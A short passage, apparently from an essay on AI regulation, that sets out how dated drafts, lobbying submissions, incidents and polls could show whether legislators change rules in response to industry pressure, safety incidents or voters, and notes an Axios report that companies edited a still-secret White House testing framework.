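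Drafts and lobbying records could show why a rule changed. A researcher would choose a set of bills before knowing their outcomes, then date every amendment, company submission, incident and poll. If growth arguments mattered most, legislators would cut companies' duties soon after companies warned about jobs or investment, and would repeat those warnings in their notes. If concern about danger mattered most, legislators would add duties within weeks of an incident to address what had gone wrong. If they were responding to voters, those facing close elections would respond most strongly.

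Outsiders can't yet do this for the most important federal rules. Axios reports that companies sent the White House their edits to a draft of its still-secret testing framework, then saw the final version at a meeting where they weren't allowed to photograph it.
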